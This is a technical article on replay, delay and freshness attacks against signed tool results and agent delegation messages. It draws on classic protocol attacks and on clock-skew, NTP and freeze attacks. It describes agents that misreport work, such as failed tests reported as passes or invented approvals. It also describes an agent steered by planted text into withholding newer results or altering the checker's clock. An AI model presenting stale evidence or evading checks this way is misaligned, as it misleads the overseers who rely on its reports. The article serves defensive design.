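# Replay and freshness attacks on signed tool results and agent messages

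## What a signature does not say about time

In a replay attack, someone presents a genuine message a second time, or late, or to a receiver or task its author did not intend, and the receiver acts on it as though it were new. A digital signature, the usual proof of where a message came from, does not stop this, because the attacker alters nothing and needs no secret key. Designers of banking systems, car keys and login protocols have worked on the problem for decades. It now also arises with AI agents, because they pass messages to one another, store them, and sometimes act on them hours or days later.

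An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step and other software carries it out. The model requests a step through a *tool call*, which names a function and its arguments, for example to run a test suite or look up an order. The *tool result* is whatever the function returns, and it becomes a signed tool result when the service that ran the function adds its signature. Agents also act on *delegation messages*, in which a person or an agent authorises another agent to do something within stated limits. In a typical case from *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), a proposed format for agent messages that carry their own evidence, a person named Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. Agent A then uses that approval to ask agent B to refund $120.

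Many of these messages pass through proxies, queues, caches, memory stores or other agents between the signer and the program that acts on them. A *carrier* is anything that passes on a signed message it did not sign. The *receiver* is the program or agent that checks the message and may act on it.

### What the check establishes

To sign a message m, a service runs a signing function on m and on a private key that it shows to nobody. The output is a short string, the signature s. Anybody who has the matching public key pk can then compute

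Verify(pk, m, s)

which comes out as 1 if the holder of the private key signed exactly m. It comes out as 0 if a different key made the signature, or if a single character of m has changed since. A result of 1 therefore establishes origin (who signed) and integrity (nobody has altered the text). Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, describes the signatures that mail systems put on email in just these terms: the recipient can authenticate the domain from which the mail came and the integrity of the signed content.

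A message authentication code, or MAC, does a similar job to a signature with one secret key that sender and receiver share. It lets the receiver detect changes made in transit and be sure of the originator, the guarantees that the course chapter *Message Authentication* treats as central to the subject. But anyone able to check a MAC can also change the data and compute a new code, as the lecture slides *Cryptography Lecture 8* point out, whereas the public key that checks a signature cannot be used to make one. A MAC therefore suits two parties who trust each other. If a third agent had to check the same result, sharing the MAC key with it would let it forge new results, so it would not need to replay old ones.

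Time is not an input to either check. Verify takes three arguments, and none of them is a clock or a record of what the receiver has already seen. The same arguments therefore give the same answer at any time, however often they are presented, and on any receiver's computer, even if the signer has never heard of that receiver. Withdrawing the key does change the outcome, but Ghosh notes that everything the key signed then fails, and honest senders have to ask again. The signer can also write the date and time into m. The signature protects that timestamp from alteration, but the receiver still has to compare it with its own clock.

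Protocol designers therefore treat protection against replay as a separate item. Shirey's entry on the Encapsulating Security Payload, a protocol that protects internet traffic packet by packet, lists an anti-replay service beside data-origin authentication and integrity. Which of these services a connection gets depends partly on the options selected when its two ends set it up. *A replay-attack resistant message authentication scheme using time-based keying hash functions* (2016) notes that MACs built from hash functions, which many internet applications use as makeshift signatures, resist impersonation and tampering but do not prevent replay on their own.

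### Six hours on a release branch

Suppose an agent publishes a new version of a program once the tests pass on the release branch, the copy of the code that will become that version. At 09:00 on Monday, a test service signs the message "the tests for the release branch passed". At 11:00 a programmer changes the code, and the tests now fail. At 15:00 a carrier shows the release agent the 09:00 message. Verify correctly gives 1, because the test service did sign the message, which was true at the time. If the agent checks only the signature, it will publish broken software.

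People usually say such a message lacks *freshness*. The word covers four properties, and a message can have any three without the fourth.

A message has *recency* if its signer produced it no longer ago than a stated limit. Suppose the release agent accepts test results up to one hour old. It requests a test run at 09:00 and the service signs the result at once, but the reply sits in a queue until 15:00. Nobody changes the code in the meantime. The reply answers the agent's own request, the agent has never seen it before, and the tests would still pass, but the reply lacks recency. The agent therefore rejects a result that is still correct and has to request another test run. Age limits normally cause some unnecessary reruns like this, because age is only a rough indicator of whether a result still holds.

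*Single acceptance* means that the receiver acts on a given message at most once. Suppose the release agent gets the 09:00 message at 09:01, publishes the new version and emails the customers. The queue doesn't receive the agent's acknowledgement and delivers the message again at 09:06, so the agent publishes again and every customer gets a second email. The message is only six minutes old, it belongs to this agent and this release, and the tests still pass. In Ghosh's example, two copies of agent A's request each fall under Alice's limit of $200, but a receiver that kept no record of the first would pay out $240.

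*Binding* means that the signature covers the request, the receiver and the task to which the message belongs. Suppose the test service signs only "the tests passed", without naming a branch. It does so at 14:58 for another product, and at 15:00 the carrier hands that message to the release agent. The message is two minutes old, nobody has acted on it, and it is true of the code that the service tested, but it has nothing to do with this release. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of genuine tool results that turn up in the wrong place, gives an example from an online shop. The result of looking up the status of order 1837 ends up in a separate task to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels order 1837. So the signature has to cover the request, the receiver and the task, and somebody has to compare them with the task in hand.

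A message has *currency* if what it says is still true when the receiver acts on it. A genuine message that has lost currency is *stale*. Suppose the release agent asks for a test run, the service signs "passed" at 14:50, and a programmer changes the code at 14:55. At 15:00 the agent receives the reply to its own request for the first time. Recency, single acceptance and binding all hold, but the release is still broken. The change is recorded in the code repository, so the agent can't detect it from the signature or from its own records of past messages. Sometimes better wording helps. If the service signs "the tests passed on this exact version of the code" and identifies the version, that statement stays true, and the agent can compare the version with the one it is about to publish.

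The 15:00 message in the original story lacks currency, whatever rules the release agent follows. It lacks recency if the agent's limit is one hour, but not if the limit is a day. It lacks binding if the agent sent a new request at 15:00 and requires a reply to that request. It does satisfy single acceptance, because the agent has never acted on it, so an agent that guards only against duplicates would go ahead.

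Zhi and colleagues write B(r, C) = 1 when a tool result r fits an execution context C, and B(r, C) = 0 when it does not. The context includes the task, the state of the outside world and the point the execution has reached. Their "misbinding" therefore includes stale results and results that arrive twice, so it is broader than the failure of binding defined above. Unlike B, Verify does not take C as an argument.

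### The kinds of replay

*A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (Syverson, 1994) defines replay as the capture of a message, or part of one, for later use. In its opening example, Ann signs a request to move money from one bank account to another. Eve cannot read the request or produce one like it, but if she can guess which message it is, she can copy it and send it again, and the receiving machine will move the money twice. The definition applies whether the original message arrives or the attacker blocks it, and the attacker may be an outsider or a legitimate participant who misuses the system.

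Applied to the release agent, the main kinds look like this.

| What the carrier does | In the release example | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the message to the same receiver | The agent gets the 09:00 result twice and publishes twice | Single acceptance |
| Sends it to another receiver | A result meant for an agent that writes progress reports reaches the release agent | Binding |
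| Moves it to another task | The result for last month's version turns up in the work on this one | Binding |
| Delays it | The 09:00 result first arrives at 15:00 | Recency, and currency if the code has changed |
| Holds back a newer message and shows an older one | The service signs "failed" at 11:30, and the carrier passes on only the 09:00 "passed" | Currency |

An attacker can defeat a system that accepts each message only once by delaying a message. Some thieves do this with car keys whose codes work a single time. A device near the car jams and records the driver's signal. When the driver presses the button again, the device jams and records the second code while it plays back the first. The car opens, the driver suspects nothing, and the thief has an unused code for later.

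A withheld newer message is even harder to notice, because nothing the receiver sees looks wrong. Only the "failed" message would reveal the problem, and the receiver never gets it.

Syverson classifies replays by destination and origin. A replayed message may go back to its own sender (a reflection), to a third party, or to the intended receiver after a delay (a straight replay). The attacker may take the message from the current run, where a "run" is one complete execution of a protocol, or from another run, which may be long finished or may overlap with the current one. This classification shows which replays each countermeasure stops. Checking a message's age helps only against messages from before the current run. Tying each message to its run exposes messages from other runs, including overlapping ones, but not messages reused within the same run. Writing the sender's name into the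 message stops reflections but not straight replays or diversions to third parties.

One of his attacks shows why checking age alone is not enough. The protocol, a variant of one by Yahalom, gives Ann and Bob a new secret key with the help of a server that both trust. Eve, posing as Ann, opens an exchange with Bob and then opens a second before the first ends. She has to supply a random number in the second exchange, and she sends the two random numbers from the first joined together. Bob encrypts them, along with Ann's name, under the key he shares with the server. Eve intercepts this text and returns it to Bob as the closing message of the first exchange, where he expects a text that the server prepared. He finds a random number that Eve already knows where the new secret key should be, and he takes it for the key. Every message is only moments old, and Bob himself encrypted the text that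 deceives him. The attack works only if Bob's software is lax enough about formats to accept two joined numbers as one and a random number as a key.

Overlapping runs, a special case for the protocols of the 1990s, are normal for an agent that works on several tasks at once, and mix-ups happen even without an attacker. Zhi and colleagues cite a report from users of LangGraph.js, a toolkit for building agents, that data from one conversation thread leaked into the tool calls of another. They also cite a vulnerability in a software kit for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for calling tools, that could send a correct response to the wrong client.

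### When replay matters

Many signed messages are harmless to replay. If a publisher signs a statement that a file has a given checksum, anyone can present that statement for years and it will still serve its purpose. Replay matters when the effect of a message depends on how often, where or when the receiver acts on it, as with a payment, a permission or a report on something that changes.

It also matters who holds the key. A dishonest test service doesn't need to replay the 09:00 message, because at 15:00 it can sign a new one with a false "passed" result and the right time, request and receiver. The new message has recency and binding, and nobody has acted on it before. Ghosh makes the same point about agents that sign their own reports: "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." Replay is an attack used by a carrier that cannot sign messages itself.

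Ghosh's protocol therefore takes the signing key away from the agent. A separate service signs records of the agent's tool calls in a log that the agent cannot write to, and the agent attaches records from that log to support its claims. To test the design, Ghosh assembled 926 messages from real runs, of which 712 were lies: invented approvals, failed calls reported as successes, doctored records, and borrowed permissions. The receiver rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven, and accepted 10. All 10 cited genuine but outdated records. In five, a test suite had passed and then failed after the code changed, and the sender presented the pass. In the other five, a program had written a file twice, and the sender cited the earlier version.

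This is the release-branch example with real test runs, and it ended in failure every time. Ghosh also modelled the checks of six deployed protocols on the same messages, and all six models accepted the same ten lies. Ghosh chose how many lies to include, so the figure of ten doesn't show how common they are, and the models follow the protocols' specifications rather than running their actual software. The reason for the failure is general, though. A record can show that a test run happened, but no selection of records can show that nothing has happened since, because whoever picks the records can leave out later ones.

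In agent systems, another agent often chooses which signed result to pass on. A coding agent may hold both the 09:00 "passed" and the 11:30 "failed" and give the release agent only the "passed". It can do this without being designed to be malicious, because text that an attacker has planted in a web page or an email can steer a language model that reads it. An encrypted connection does not prevent this, because it protects a message only between its two ends, and the coding agent is one of them. The coding agent receives the test result decrypted, can keep it for any length of time, and can then send it over another encrypted connection.

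Ordinary faults can also replay a signed result. Zhi and colleagues treat a faulty component as equivalent to an adversary. Their examples include a store from which a crashed task recovers its results, a queue that delivers the same message twice, and a cache that restores an old session. Many of the language models they tested acted on the misplaced results. Memory stores create a similar problem over a longer period, because agents in use today save calls that worked and reuse them in later sessions. According to *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026), the validity of such an entry is decided once, when the agent writes it, and the interface provides no way to state when the entry stops being valid.

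Even a careful observer can find it hard to tell that a carrier has served something old. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested whether AI search services answer from outdated copies of web pages, and counted an answer as stale only if a control answer matched the page and the service's answer did not. Anthropic's service reports when it fetched each page, and its result was clear, with 20 stale answers against 3 cases in which only the control failed to match the page. The answers from OpenAI, Google and xAI did not show what the service had fetched or when. Their counts (10 against 9, 17 against 13 and 12 against 4) were inconclusive, and the researchers could not confidently tell a stale answer from a wrong one. A receiver is normally in a worse position than the researchers, because it has no reference copy of the page to compare with the answer.

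## Timestamps, expiry windows and clock skew

A signed timestamp lets a receiver reject messages that are too old. *Timestamps in key distribution protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) examined what happens when an attacker obtains an old key, and designers of login protocols later adopted timestamps for this purpose.

### The Denning–Sacco attack

The protocol they attacked was published by Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder in 1978. It gives Alice and Bob a *session key*, a secret key for one conversation, with the help of a server that both trust. The server shares one long-term key with Alice and another with Bob. Alice and Bob each choose a *nonce*, a value used only once.

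1. Alice sends the server her name, Bob's name and her nonce.
2. The server makes a new session key K. It also makes a packet for Bob, which holds K and Alice's name, encrypted under Bob's long-term key. It sends Alice her nonce, Bob's name, K and the packet, all encrypted under Alice's long-term key.
3. Alice forwards the packet to Bob.
4. Bob opens the packet and sends Alice his own nonce, encrypted under K.
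5. Alice decrypts Bob's nonce, adds one, and returns the result encrypted under K.

Alice finds her own nonce in the server's reply, so she knows the reply is new. Bob can't tell whether the packet is new, because the exchange of his nonce shows him that somebody who holds K is answering now, but not when the server made K.

Suppose Eve recorded the packet a year ago and has since obtained that conversation's K, perhaps from a discarded computer. She sends Bob the recorded packet. Bob opens it, finds a key and Alice's name, and encrypts a nonce under the old key. Eve decrypts the nonce, adds one and sends it back. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice. Eve never needed either long-term key, and neither Alice nor the server took part. She can repeat this for as long as Bob keeps his long-term key.

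Denning and Sacco fixed this by having the server put a timestamp T in the packet, next to K and Alice's name. Bob compares T with his clock and rejects the packet if it is old. Since T shows Bob that the key is new, he can also skip his nonce exchange, which saves two messages.

Bob could instead give Alice a nonce at the start for the server to include in the packet. This works without clocks but adds messages. Kerberos, the login system of Windows networks, descends from the Needham–Schroeder protocol and uses timestamps. In *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces*, Neuman and Stubblebine (1993) acknowledged the security worries about timestamps but argued that they are necessary if a user is to log in several times without going back to the authentication server each time.

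The shortened protocol has a weakness that Gavin Lowe published in 1997 and that LSV, a French research laboratory, lists in its catalogue of protocols. Eve copies the packet as Alice sends it and delivers the copy immediately. T is still recent, so Bob concludes that Alice wants a second session and accepts the key again. The timestamp lets Bob reject old packets but not recent duplicates, so he also needs a record of the packets he has already accepted, which the next section describes.

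### The acceptance rule

Let t be the timestamp in a message and *now* the time on the receiver's clock. The receiver chooses a maximum age W and a tolerance δ for timestamps that seem to lie in the future. It accepts the message only if

t − δ ≤ now ≤ t + W

The span between the two limits is the *acceptance window*. The tolerance δ is needed because two clocks rarely agree exactly. Without it, a receiver whose clock is a second slow would reject messages that arrive immediately. With W = 300 seconds and δ = 30 seconds, the receiver accepts a message stamped 12:00:00 from 11:59:30 to 12:05:00 on its own clock.

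The difference between the two clocks is the *clock skew*. Call it d, and count it as positive when the signer's clock is ahead of the receiver's. If the message's true age is a, the receiver calculates its age as a − d. Putting that into the rule gives

d − δ ≤ a ≤ W + d

so the true age at which the receiver stops accepting a message moves with the skew, second for second.

| Signer's clock compared with the receiver's | True age at which the receiver accepts the message |
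|---|---|
| 10 minutes slow | Never |
| 60 seconds slow | 0 to 240 seconds |
| Equal | 0 to 300 seconds |
| 30 seconds fast | 0 to 330 seconds |
| 60 seconds fast | 30 to 360 seconds |
| 1 hour fast | 59.5 to 65 minutes |

Suppose a receiver accepts messages for 300 seconds after their timestamp, and its clock may differ from the signer's by up to 30 seconds either way. The designer can then promise honest senders only 270 seconds for delivery, because the signer's clock may be slow, but has to assume that an attacker has 330 seconds, because it may be fast. The gap is twice the maximum skew. The receiver can't close it by inspecting the message, since a new message from a slow clock and an old message from an accurate clock can have the same timestamp.

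Kerberos policy in Windows allows five minutes of clock skew by default, according to Microsoft's *Setting Clock Synchronization Tolerance to Prevent Replay Attacks*. A server that accepts timestamps up to five minutes off in either direction has W = δ = 300 seconds. If the sender's clock is five minutes fast, a captured message stays valid for ten minutes. Administrators can lower the setting to make replay harder, but Microsoft warns that this may increase authentication traffic. *Kerberos Security With Clocks Adrift* (Davis and Geer, 1995) describes the political and technical burdens of keeping an organisation's clocks synchronised, and shows that a small change to Kerberos would let it work with looser synchronisation.

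### A fast clock and a patient carrier

A fast sender clock, as in the bottom row of the table, causes a worse problem than a longer window. In 1992 Li Gong showed that an attacker can hold back a message stamped by such a clock and deliver it later, when the actual time matches its timestamp.

The release agent from the first section publishes software once a test service reports that the tests passed. Suppose the test service's clock runs six hours fast. At 09:00 the service signs "passed" and stamps the message 15:00. A carrier intercepts the message and keeps it. At 09:10 an administrator corrects the clock. At 11:00 a programmer changes the code, and the tests now fail. At 15:00 the carrier delivers the stored message. The test service's clock and the release agent's clock are both accurate by then, but the signature is valid and the message appears to be seconds old, so the release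 agent publishes broken software.

Correcting the clock did not change the message that the service had already signed. A record of accepted messages doesn't help either, because the agent has never seen this one before. The carrier's delay also hides the clock fault, because if the message had arrived at 09:00, the agent would have refused it as coming from the future, and somebody might then have checked the service's clock.

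A receiver that enforces only the maximum age is more exposed, because it doesn't check whether t is in the future. It accepts every copy of the message that the carrier sends from 09:00 to 15:05.

After such a fault, the operator of the test service has to cancel the affected messages as well as correct the clock. Withdrawing the signing key would cancel them, along with everything else it signed. If the operator knows when the clock was wrong, receivers could instead refuse that service's messages with timestamps in the affected period, here 15:00 to 15:10. They would also refuse correctly timestamped messages from those ten minutes, so the service would have to sign those again afterwards.

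### Attacks on the clock itself

An attacker can also create the skew. Most computers set their clocks from network time servers, usually through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). If the attacker moves the release agent's clock back six hours, the agent will accept the 09:00 result at 15:00. Moving the test service's clock forward produces messages of the kind Gong described. Moving the agent's clock forward makes the agent refuse legitimate messages, which stops the release without any replay.

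*A Security Analysis of the NTP Protocol Version 2* (Bishop, 1990) identifies five types of attack on a time service, including impersonating a time server and altering a real server's messages. Authenticating the messages stops those two, provided the authentication doesn't depend on accurate clocks. A computer with the wrong time can't use a reply's timestamp to tell whether the reply is new, so it puts a nonce in its request, and the time server signs the nonce together with the time. The nonce has to be unpredictable. Otherwise an attacker can ask the server for the time today, using a nonce that the victim will use next week, and store the signed reply. When the victim sends that nonce, the attacker supplies the stored reply and sets the victim's clock back by a week.

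Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from delaying time messages. A computer sends a request at t₁ by its own clock, the server receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at t₄ by the computer's clock. The computer estimates how far it lags behind the server as

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2

The clock offset estimate is exact if the request and the reply take equally long. If an attacker delays only the request by D seconds, the estimate is wrong by D/2 seconds. *Encryption is Futile* (Annessi, Fabini and colleagues, 2018) studied this kind of attack on the Precision Time Protocol, which synchronizes clocks very precisely, and found that statistical analysis of encrypted traffic gives an attacker enough information to choose which messages to delay.

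For a window of several minutes, though, delay attacks matter little. The error can't exceed half of the round trip, so a computer that discards any reply slower than one second is at most half a second off. An incorrect time at the source is much more dangerous. In *NTP Servers Exposed to Long-Distance Wireless Attacks*, *SecurityWeek* reported that researchers used inexpensive devices to change the time on NTP servers wirelessly from a long distance. The servers at the top of the network take their time from reference clocks such as GPS and radio signals, and a server with the wrong time will pass it on in correctly authenticated messages.

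NCC Group's *Time as an Attack Surface* warns that subtle manipulation of time can bypass authentication controls without triggering obvious alarms. A coding agent with administrator rights on the computer that checks its messages can set that computer's clock, and text planted by an attacker could prompt it to do so. Checking the messages on a different machine removes that route.

### Issued at, not before, expires

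A message can contain up to three time fields. *Issued at* is the time of signing, and the signer sets it. *Not before* and *expires* limit the period in which a message or credential is valid. A *credential* is a signed permission or proof of identity that its holder presents to others, and its issuer chooses these limits. The receiver chooses the maximum age W, which usually doesn't appear in the message.

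The difference shows in the refund example. Alice signs an approval that is good from 14:00 to 15:00, and agent A uses it in a request that it signs at 14:40. Let t be the time on the request, and let n and e be the approval's "not before" and "expires". The receiver, agent B, applies both of these tests:

t − δ ≤ now ≤ t + W

n − δ ≤ now < e + δ

With W = 300 seconds, B accepts the request at 14:42. If a carrier presents it at 14:50, B refuses it as too old, although Alice's approval is still valid. If A signs a new request at 15:02, B refuses it because the approval has expired, even though the request is recent enough. A later section discusses what should happen when authority expires while work is under way.

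Two widely used standards name these times. *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny) defines how to sign web requests and responses. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines a compact format for signed statements, called claims, that login and authorisation services issue as credentials.

| Time | Who sets it | HTTP Message Signatures | JSON Web Token |
|---|---|---|---|
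| Issued at | Signer | `created`, recommended | `iat`, optional |
| Not before | Signer or issuer | No field | `nbf`, optional |
| Expires | Signer or issuer | `expires`, optional | `exp`, optional |
| Maximum age | Receiver | Left to the application | Left to the application |

Both formats also have an optional field for a unique value (`nonce` in HTTP Message Signatures and `jti` in JSON Web Tokens), which a receiver can use to recognise repeats.

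In RFC 9421, a signature always covers its own parameters, so a carrier can't change `created` without breaking the signature. RFC 9421 treats `expires` as a hint that gives the time after which the signer no longer vouches for the signature, and a receiver may refuse the message earlier. One example sets `expires` 300 seconds after `created`. A maximum age and the rejection of expired signatures are among the requirements that an application *might* add, so a program can follow the basic checking procedure without enforcing a particular window. RFC 9421 does require applications to specify which parameters a signature must have. It also advises receivers to calculate age from `created` rather than the HTTP `Date` header, because the two can differ.

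Jones is stricter about expiry. If a token has an `exp` claim, the receiver must reject it from that time on, apart from a small leeway for clock skew, usually no more than a few minutes. The same leeway applies to `nbf`. But `exp`, `nbf` and `iat` are all optional, and a token with none of them can stay valid indefinitely. One Go token library does not reject a token for missing time claims, and it allows no leeway for clock skew. A developer may wrongly assume that a token that passes the library's standard check is recent.

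Jones gives no rule for rejecting a token based on its `iat` claim, noting only that a receiver can use the claim to work out the token's age. The report *the iat claim and clock skew issues* raised the resulting uncertainty with the maintainers of OpenID Connect, a login standard that uses these tokens. The specification allows a leeway on `exp` but doesn't specify whether a receiver should accept a token issued slightly in the future by the receiver's clock, which is the case that matters for a defence against Gong's attack. Two programs that both follow the specification can therefore disagree about the same token.

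It makes sense for the receiver to make the final decision on how old a message can be, because the signer often can't know what the message will be used for. An agent that writes weekly progress reports can use a day-old test result, but the release agent can't. The signer may also know something relevant, such as that a new test run will replace the result at midnight. The receiver can take both into account by rejecting the message once either its own age limit or the signer's expiry time has passed.

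### The freeze attack

Designers of software updates have had to deal with carriers that withhold newer messages, because a computer checking for a new version will accept a genuine old reply. An attacker between the computer and the download server can record today's signed list of files and supply it forever, so the computer never detects that a security fix exists. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The same project defends against a rollback attack, in which the attacker presents files older than those the computer has already seen.

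Version numbers stop rollback because the computer can refuse any number lower than the last one it accepted. They don't stop a freeze, because a frozen list has the same number as the last one accepted, and an honest server would also send that number if there had been no update.

The defence is to make the answer "nothing new" expire. Under the specification of The Update Framework, an automated process regularly signs a small file, the timestamp file, which identifies the newest list of available software and has an expiry date. A computer looking for updates goes through these steps:

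1. It records the time at which the update check starts.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature.
3. It refuses a version number lower than the one it already has.
4. It compares the expiry date with the recorded start time. If the file has expired, it stops and reports a possible freeze attack.

The attacker can still prevent the update by blocking the connection, but the computer can now detect that something is wrong. The attacker can hide a new version only until the latest timestamp file they hold expires. The timestamp key has to stay on a connected machine because it is used to sign so often. The designers accept this because the software itself is authenticated with other keys, which are kept offline. Someone who steals the timestamp key could prolong a freeze but couldn't get a malicious program installed with that key alone.

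The release agent could use the same method. Suppose the test service signs a statement every ten minutes, such as "the newest result for the release branch is number 57, passed", and each statement expires after fifteen minutes. The service signs that one at 11:20. At 11:30 the tests fail, and the service signs "the newest result is number 58, failed". A carrier who withholds the new statement can show the agent the old one until 11:35, after which the agent has no valid statement and stops. Even if the tests fail immediately after a signing, the carrier can hide the failure for at most fifteen minutes, plus any clock skew.

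This takes 144 signatures a day, which is little computation, but the service has to look up the newest result each time. If it only puts a new date on result 57, its messages are recent but not current, and the agent can't detect the problem from their age. The statement also covers only the newest test result. If nobody has run the tests since the code changed at 11:00, result 57 is still the newest and the statement is correct, so the agent also has to check that result 57 belongs to the exact version of the code it is about to publish.

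### Work that outlasts the window

A five-minute window suits a program that sends a request and waits for the answer. An agent that works for days often breaks this pattern:

- A queue holds a message that the service signed at 14:00:00, because the program that should process it is down until 14:20. The receiver refuses it, although nobody has attacked anything.
- An agent signs a request at 17:50 on Friday, and it needs a manager's approval before it goes to the payment service. The manager approves it at 09:00 on Monday, when the request is more than 63 hours old.
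- An operator pauses an agent overnight. The results of its tool calls arrive within seconds, but the agent checks their timestamps only when it resumes in the morning.

The expiry window needs to cover the time between signing a result and checking it, however long the task takes. If a three-day task makes a thousand tool calls and checks each result on arrival, a five-minute window is plenty. If the agent pauses overnight, a small program that keeps running could check each result on arrival and record the time. That shows only that the result was recent when it arrived, so the agent still has to decide on Tuesday morning whether to act on what was true on Monday evening.

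Widening the window is the quickest repair and the one that weakens security most. A window of three days would let the approved request through, but it would also let an attacker replay a captured copy of that request, or of any other message under the same rule, for three days. The receiver would have to keep its record of accepted messages for longer as well. If one kind of message needs three days, a developer can widen the window for that kind alone and leave the others at five minutes. A long window is much safer for requests to read a document than for requests to send money.

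The Update Framework has a version of the problem, because a large download can outlast the expiry date of the file that describes it. The computer therefore records when the update began and compares every expiry date with that time, so that a file valid at the start can't expire halfway through. This is sensible for an update that lasts minutes, but an agent that did the same for a three-day task would accept messages up to three days after they had expired.

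One alternative is to *sign again on delivery*. The queue stores the content, and the service signs it with the current time when the receiving program is ready. In the approval example, the agent signs its request again on Monday, after the manager has agreed, and the payment service can keep its window at five minutes. The signer must be reachable then and know whether the content is still correct. The queue can't sign in the signer's place, because its signature only shows when it passed the message on. If the queue adds its signature to the original, the receiver learns both when the service produced the result and when the queue delivered it. The receiver should still judge the result's age by the earlier time.

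Another approach is to *separate the age of a message from the life of a credential*, as Kerberos does. A user gets a ticket that lasts for hours, and with each use the user's computer sends a new timestamped proof that the user holds the key belonging to the ticket. A captured proof soon becomes useless, and the user doesn't have to log in every five minutes. For agents, Alice could sign an approval that is good for three days, and agent A could sign each request under it with a five-minute window. This works well for permissions, because the holder decides when to use them, but poorly for tool results. A coding agent can wrap a three-day-old "passed" in a message it signed one second ago, and a release agent that checks only the outer timestamp will accept the result as new.

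Under RFC 9421, the receiver can also request a new signature and choose a nonce that the signer must include. A carrier with only old messages can't supply a signature over that nonce, so the reply must be newer than the request, even if the clocks are wrong. This also defeats Gong's attack, provided nobody could predict the nonce. It requires another exchange, and the signer has to be available. The receiver should still limit how long it waits for a reply, or a carrier could hold the reply back and deliver it the next day.

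Some requests take longer to repeat than others. Asking a manager to approve the same refund twice takes up the manager's time, and people who see the same prompt repeatedly may stop reading it. It is better to ask the manager once, with a clear time limit, and have the agent sign again afterwards. Rerunning a full test suite may take an hour, but the release agent can instead send the test service a nonce and ask whether result 57 is still the newest for this exact version of the code. The service can answer from its own records in a fraction of a second.

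## Nonces, sequence numbers and records of messages already seen

A timestamp check depends on accurate clocks, and it accepts every copy of a message that arrives while the message is still recent. Protocol designers add a nonce to address both weaknesses. The guarantees it provides depend on whether the receiver or the sender chooses it.

### Two devices with one name

Suppose the release agent asks the test service for a result at 15:00. In the first version, the agent sends a long random number, called a *challenge*, with the request and accepts only a reply whose signature covers that number. As the previous section explained, the service must then have signed the reply after 15:00, whatever the clocks show. The agent deletes the number once it has accepted the reply, so a second copy matches no open request and the agent refuses it.

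In the second version, the test service picks the number and signs it together with the result. This *sender nonce* does not show when the service signed. If a carrier holds back the 09:00 "passed" until 15:00, the agent has not seen its nonce before, so the nonce does not reveal the delay. The agent can recognise a repeat only if it has already accepted the message once and kept a record.

| | Challenge | Sender nonce |
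|---|---|---|
| Who picks it | Receiver | Sender |
| Property it secures | Recency, and single acceptance if the receiver deletes it after use | Single acceptance, if the receiver keeps a record |
| What the receiver stores | Challenges that nobody has answered yet | Nonces it has already accepted |
| Requirement on the value | Nobody can predict it | The sender never reuses it |
| When the signer can sign | Only after the receiver asks | At any time |

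The `nonce` field in RFC 9421, the IETF standard for signing HTTP messages, can hold either a value the verifier supplied or one the signer generated. The signed message looks the same either way, so a developer can't tell just by looking at it whether the nonce shows that the message is recent.

### What the receiver can conclude

In 1990 Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, gave rules for working out what the parties to a protocol are entitled to believe after each message. Their logic distinguishes "Q said X", which means that Q sent X at some time and believed it then, from "Q believes X", which is about the present. A valid signature establishes only that Q said X. To get from there to the present, the receiver P needs the *nonce-verification rule*:

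P believes fresh(X), P believes Q said X ⟹ P believes Q believes X

Here fresh(X) means that nobody sent X in a message before the current run of the protocol. If P knows that X is fresh and that Q said it, P can conclude that Q still believes it. Other papers write this rule as P |≡ #(X), P |≡ Q |∼ X ⟹ P |≡ Q |≡ X.

A further rule makes a whole message fresh if any part of it is. This is why a nonce can vouch for the test result beside it:

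1. The agent made the nonce N for this request, so it believes fresh(N).
2. The service's signature covers N and the result R, so the agent believes that the service said (N, R).
3. N is fresh, so (N, R) is fresh.
4. By the nonce-verification rule, the service believes (N, R), and therefore R.
5. The agent treats the service as an authority on test results, so it believes R too.

If the sender chooses the nonce N, the argument fails at step 1, because the agent didn't make N and can't know whether it has been sent before. A timestamp can replace N, and Burrows and colleagues count timestamps as nonces, but step 1 then depends on the clocks being correct.

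The logic also assumes that whatever the parties believe during a run stays stable until the run ends. That is reasonable for a login that takes a second, but it fails in the first section's example of lost currency, where the code changed before the agent read the reply. All five steps still go through, but the conclusion is false. The nonce shows that the result is newer than the request, while the logic only assumes that the result is still true.

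Nor does the logic count how often a receiver accepts a message. Two copies that arrive in the same run both contain a fresh N. Counting comes in with *injective agreement*, one of the definitions of authentication that Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification*, arranged by strength. For the release agent and the test service it requires the following, where d stands for the data they should agree on:

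- Whenever the agent completes a run, apparently with the service, on data d, the service has previously taken part in a run with the agent on the same d.
- Each such run of the agent corresponds to a different run of the service.

Non-injective agreement requires only the first condition. If the service signs one "passed" result and the agent publishes twice because of it, the first condition holds but the second fails. Injective agreement requires both, so the agent can't accept more results than the service has signed.

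Injective agreement sets no time limit. An agent can first accept the 09:00 result at 15:00 and still satisfy it, provided the agent accepts the result only once. But if d includes a challenge that the agent issued at 15:00, the service can't have signed before then, so the agreement is also recent.

Protocol analysts often prove recency and single acceptance separately. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues did so in *PRA-TLS* (2026) for a *remote attestation* protocol, in which a computer sends a distant verifier signed evidence of the software it is running. Using Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a protocol, they proved that the verifier accepted only nonces it had issued, and that it never accepted evidence with the same nonce twice. They also checked that the model could complete a normal run, since a verifier that refuses everything would satisfy both properties.

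### Tying a result to its request

A tool call can carry a nonce, and the signed result can include that nonce, a digest of the request, or both. A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes.

A nonce alone isn't enough if a carrier can alter the request. Suppose an agent sends nonce N with a request to test the release branch, and a carrier changes "release" to "main" in transit. The service tests the main branch and signs "N, passed". The signature is valid and the nonce matches, but the result is for the wrong branch.

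A digest alone does not distinguish between identical requests sent at different times. If the agent sends "run the tests on the release branch" at 09:00 and again at 15:00, both requests have the same digest, so a carrier can answer the second with the reply to the first.

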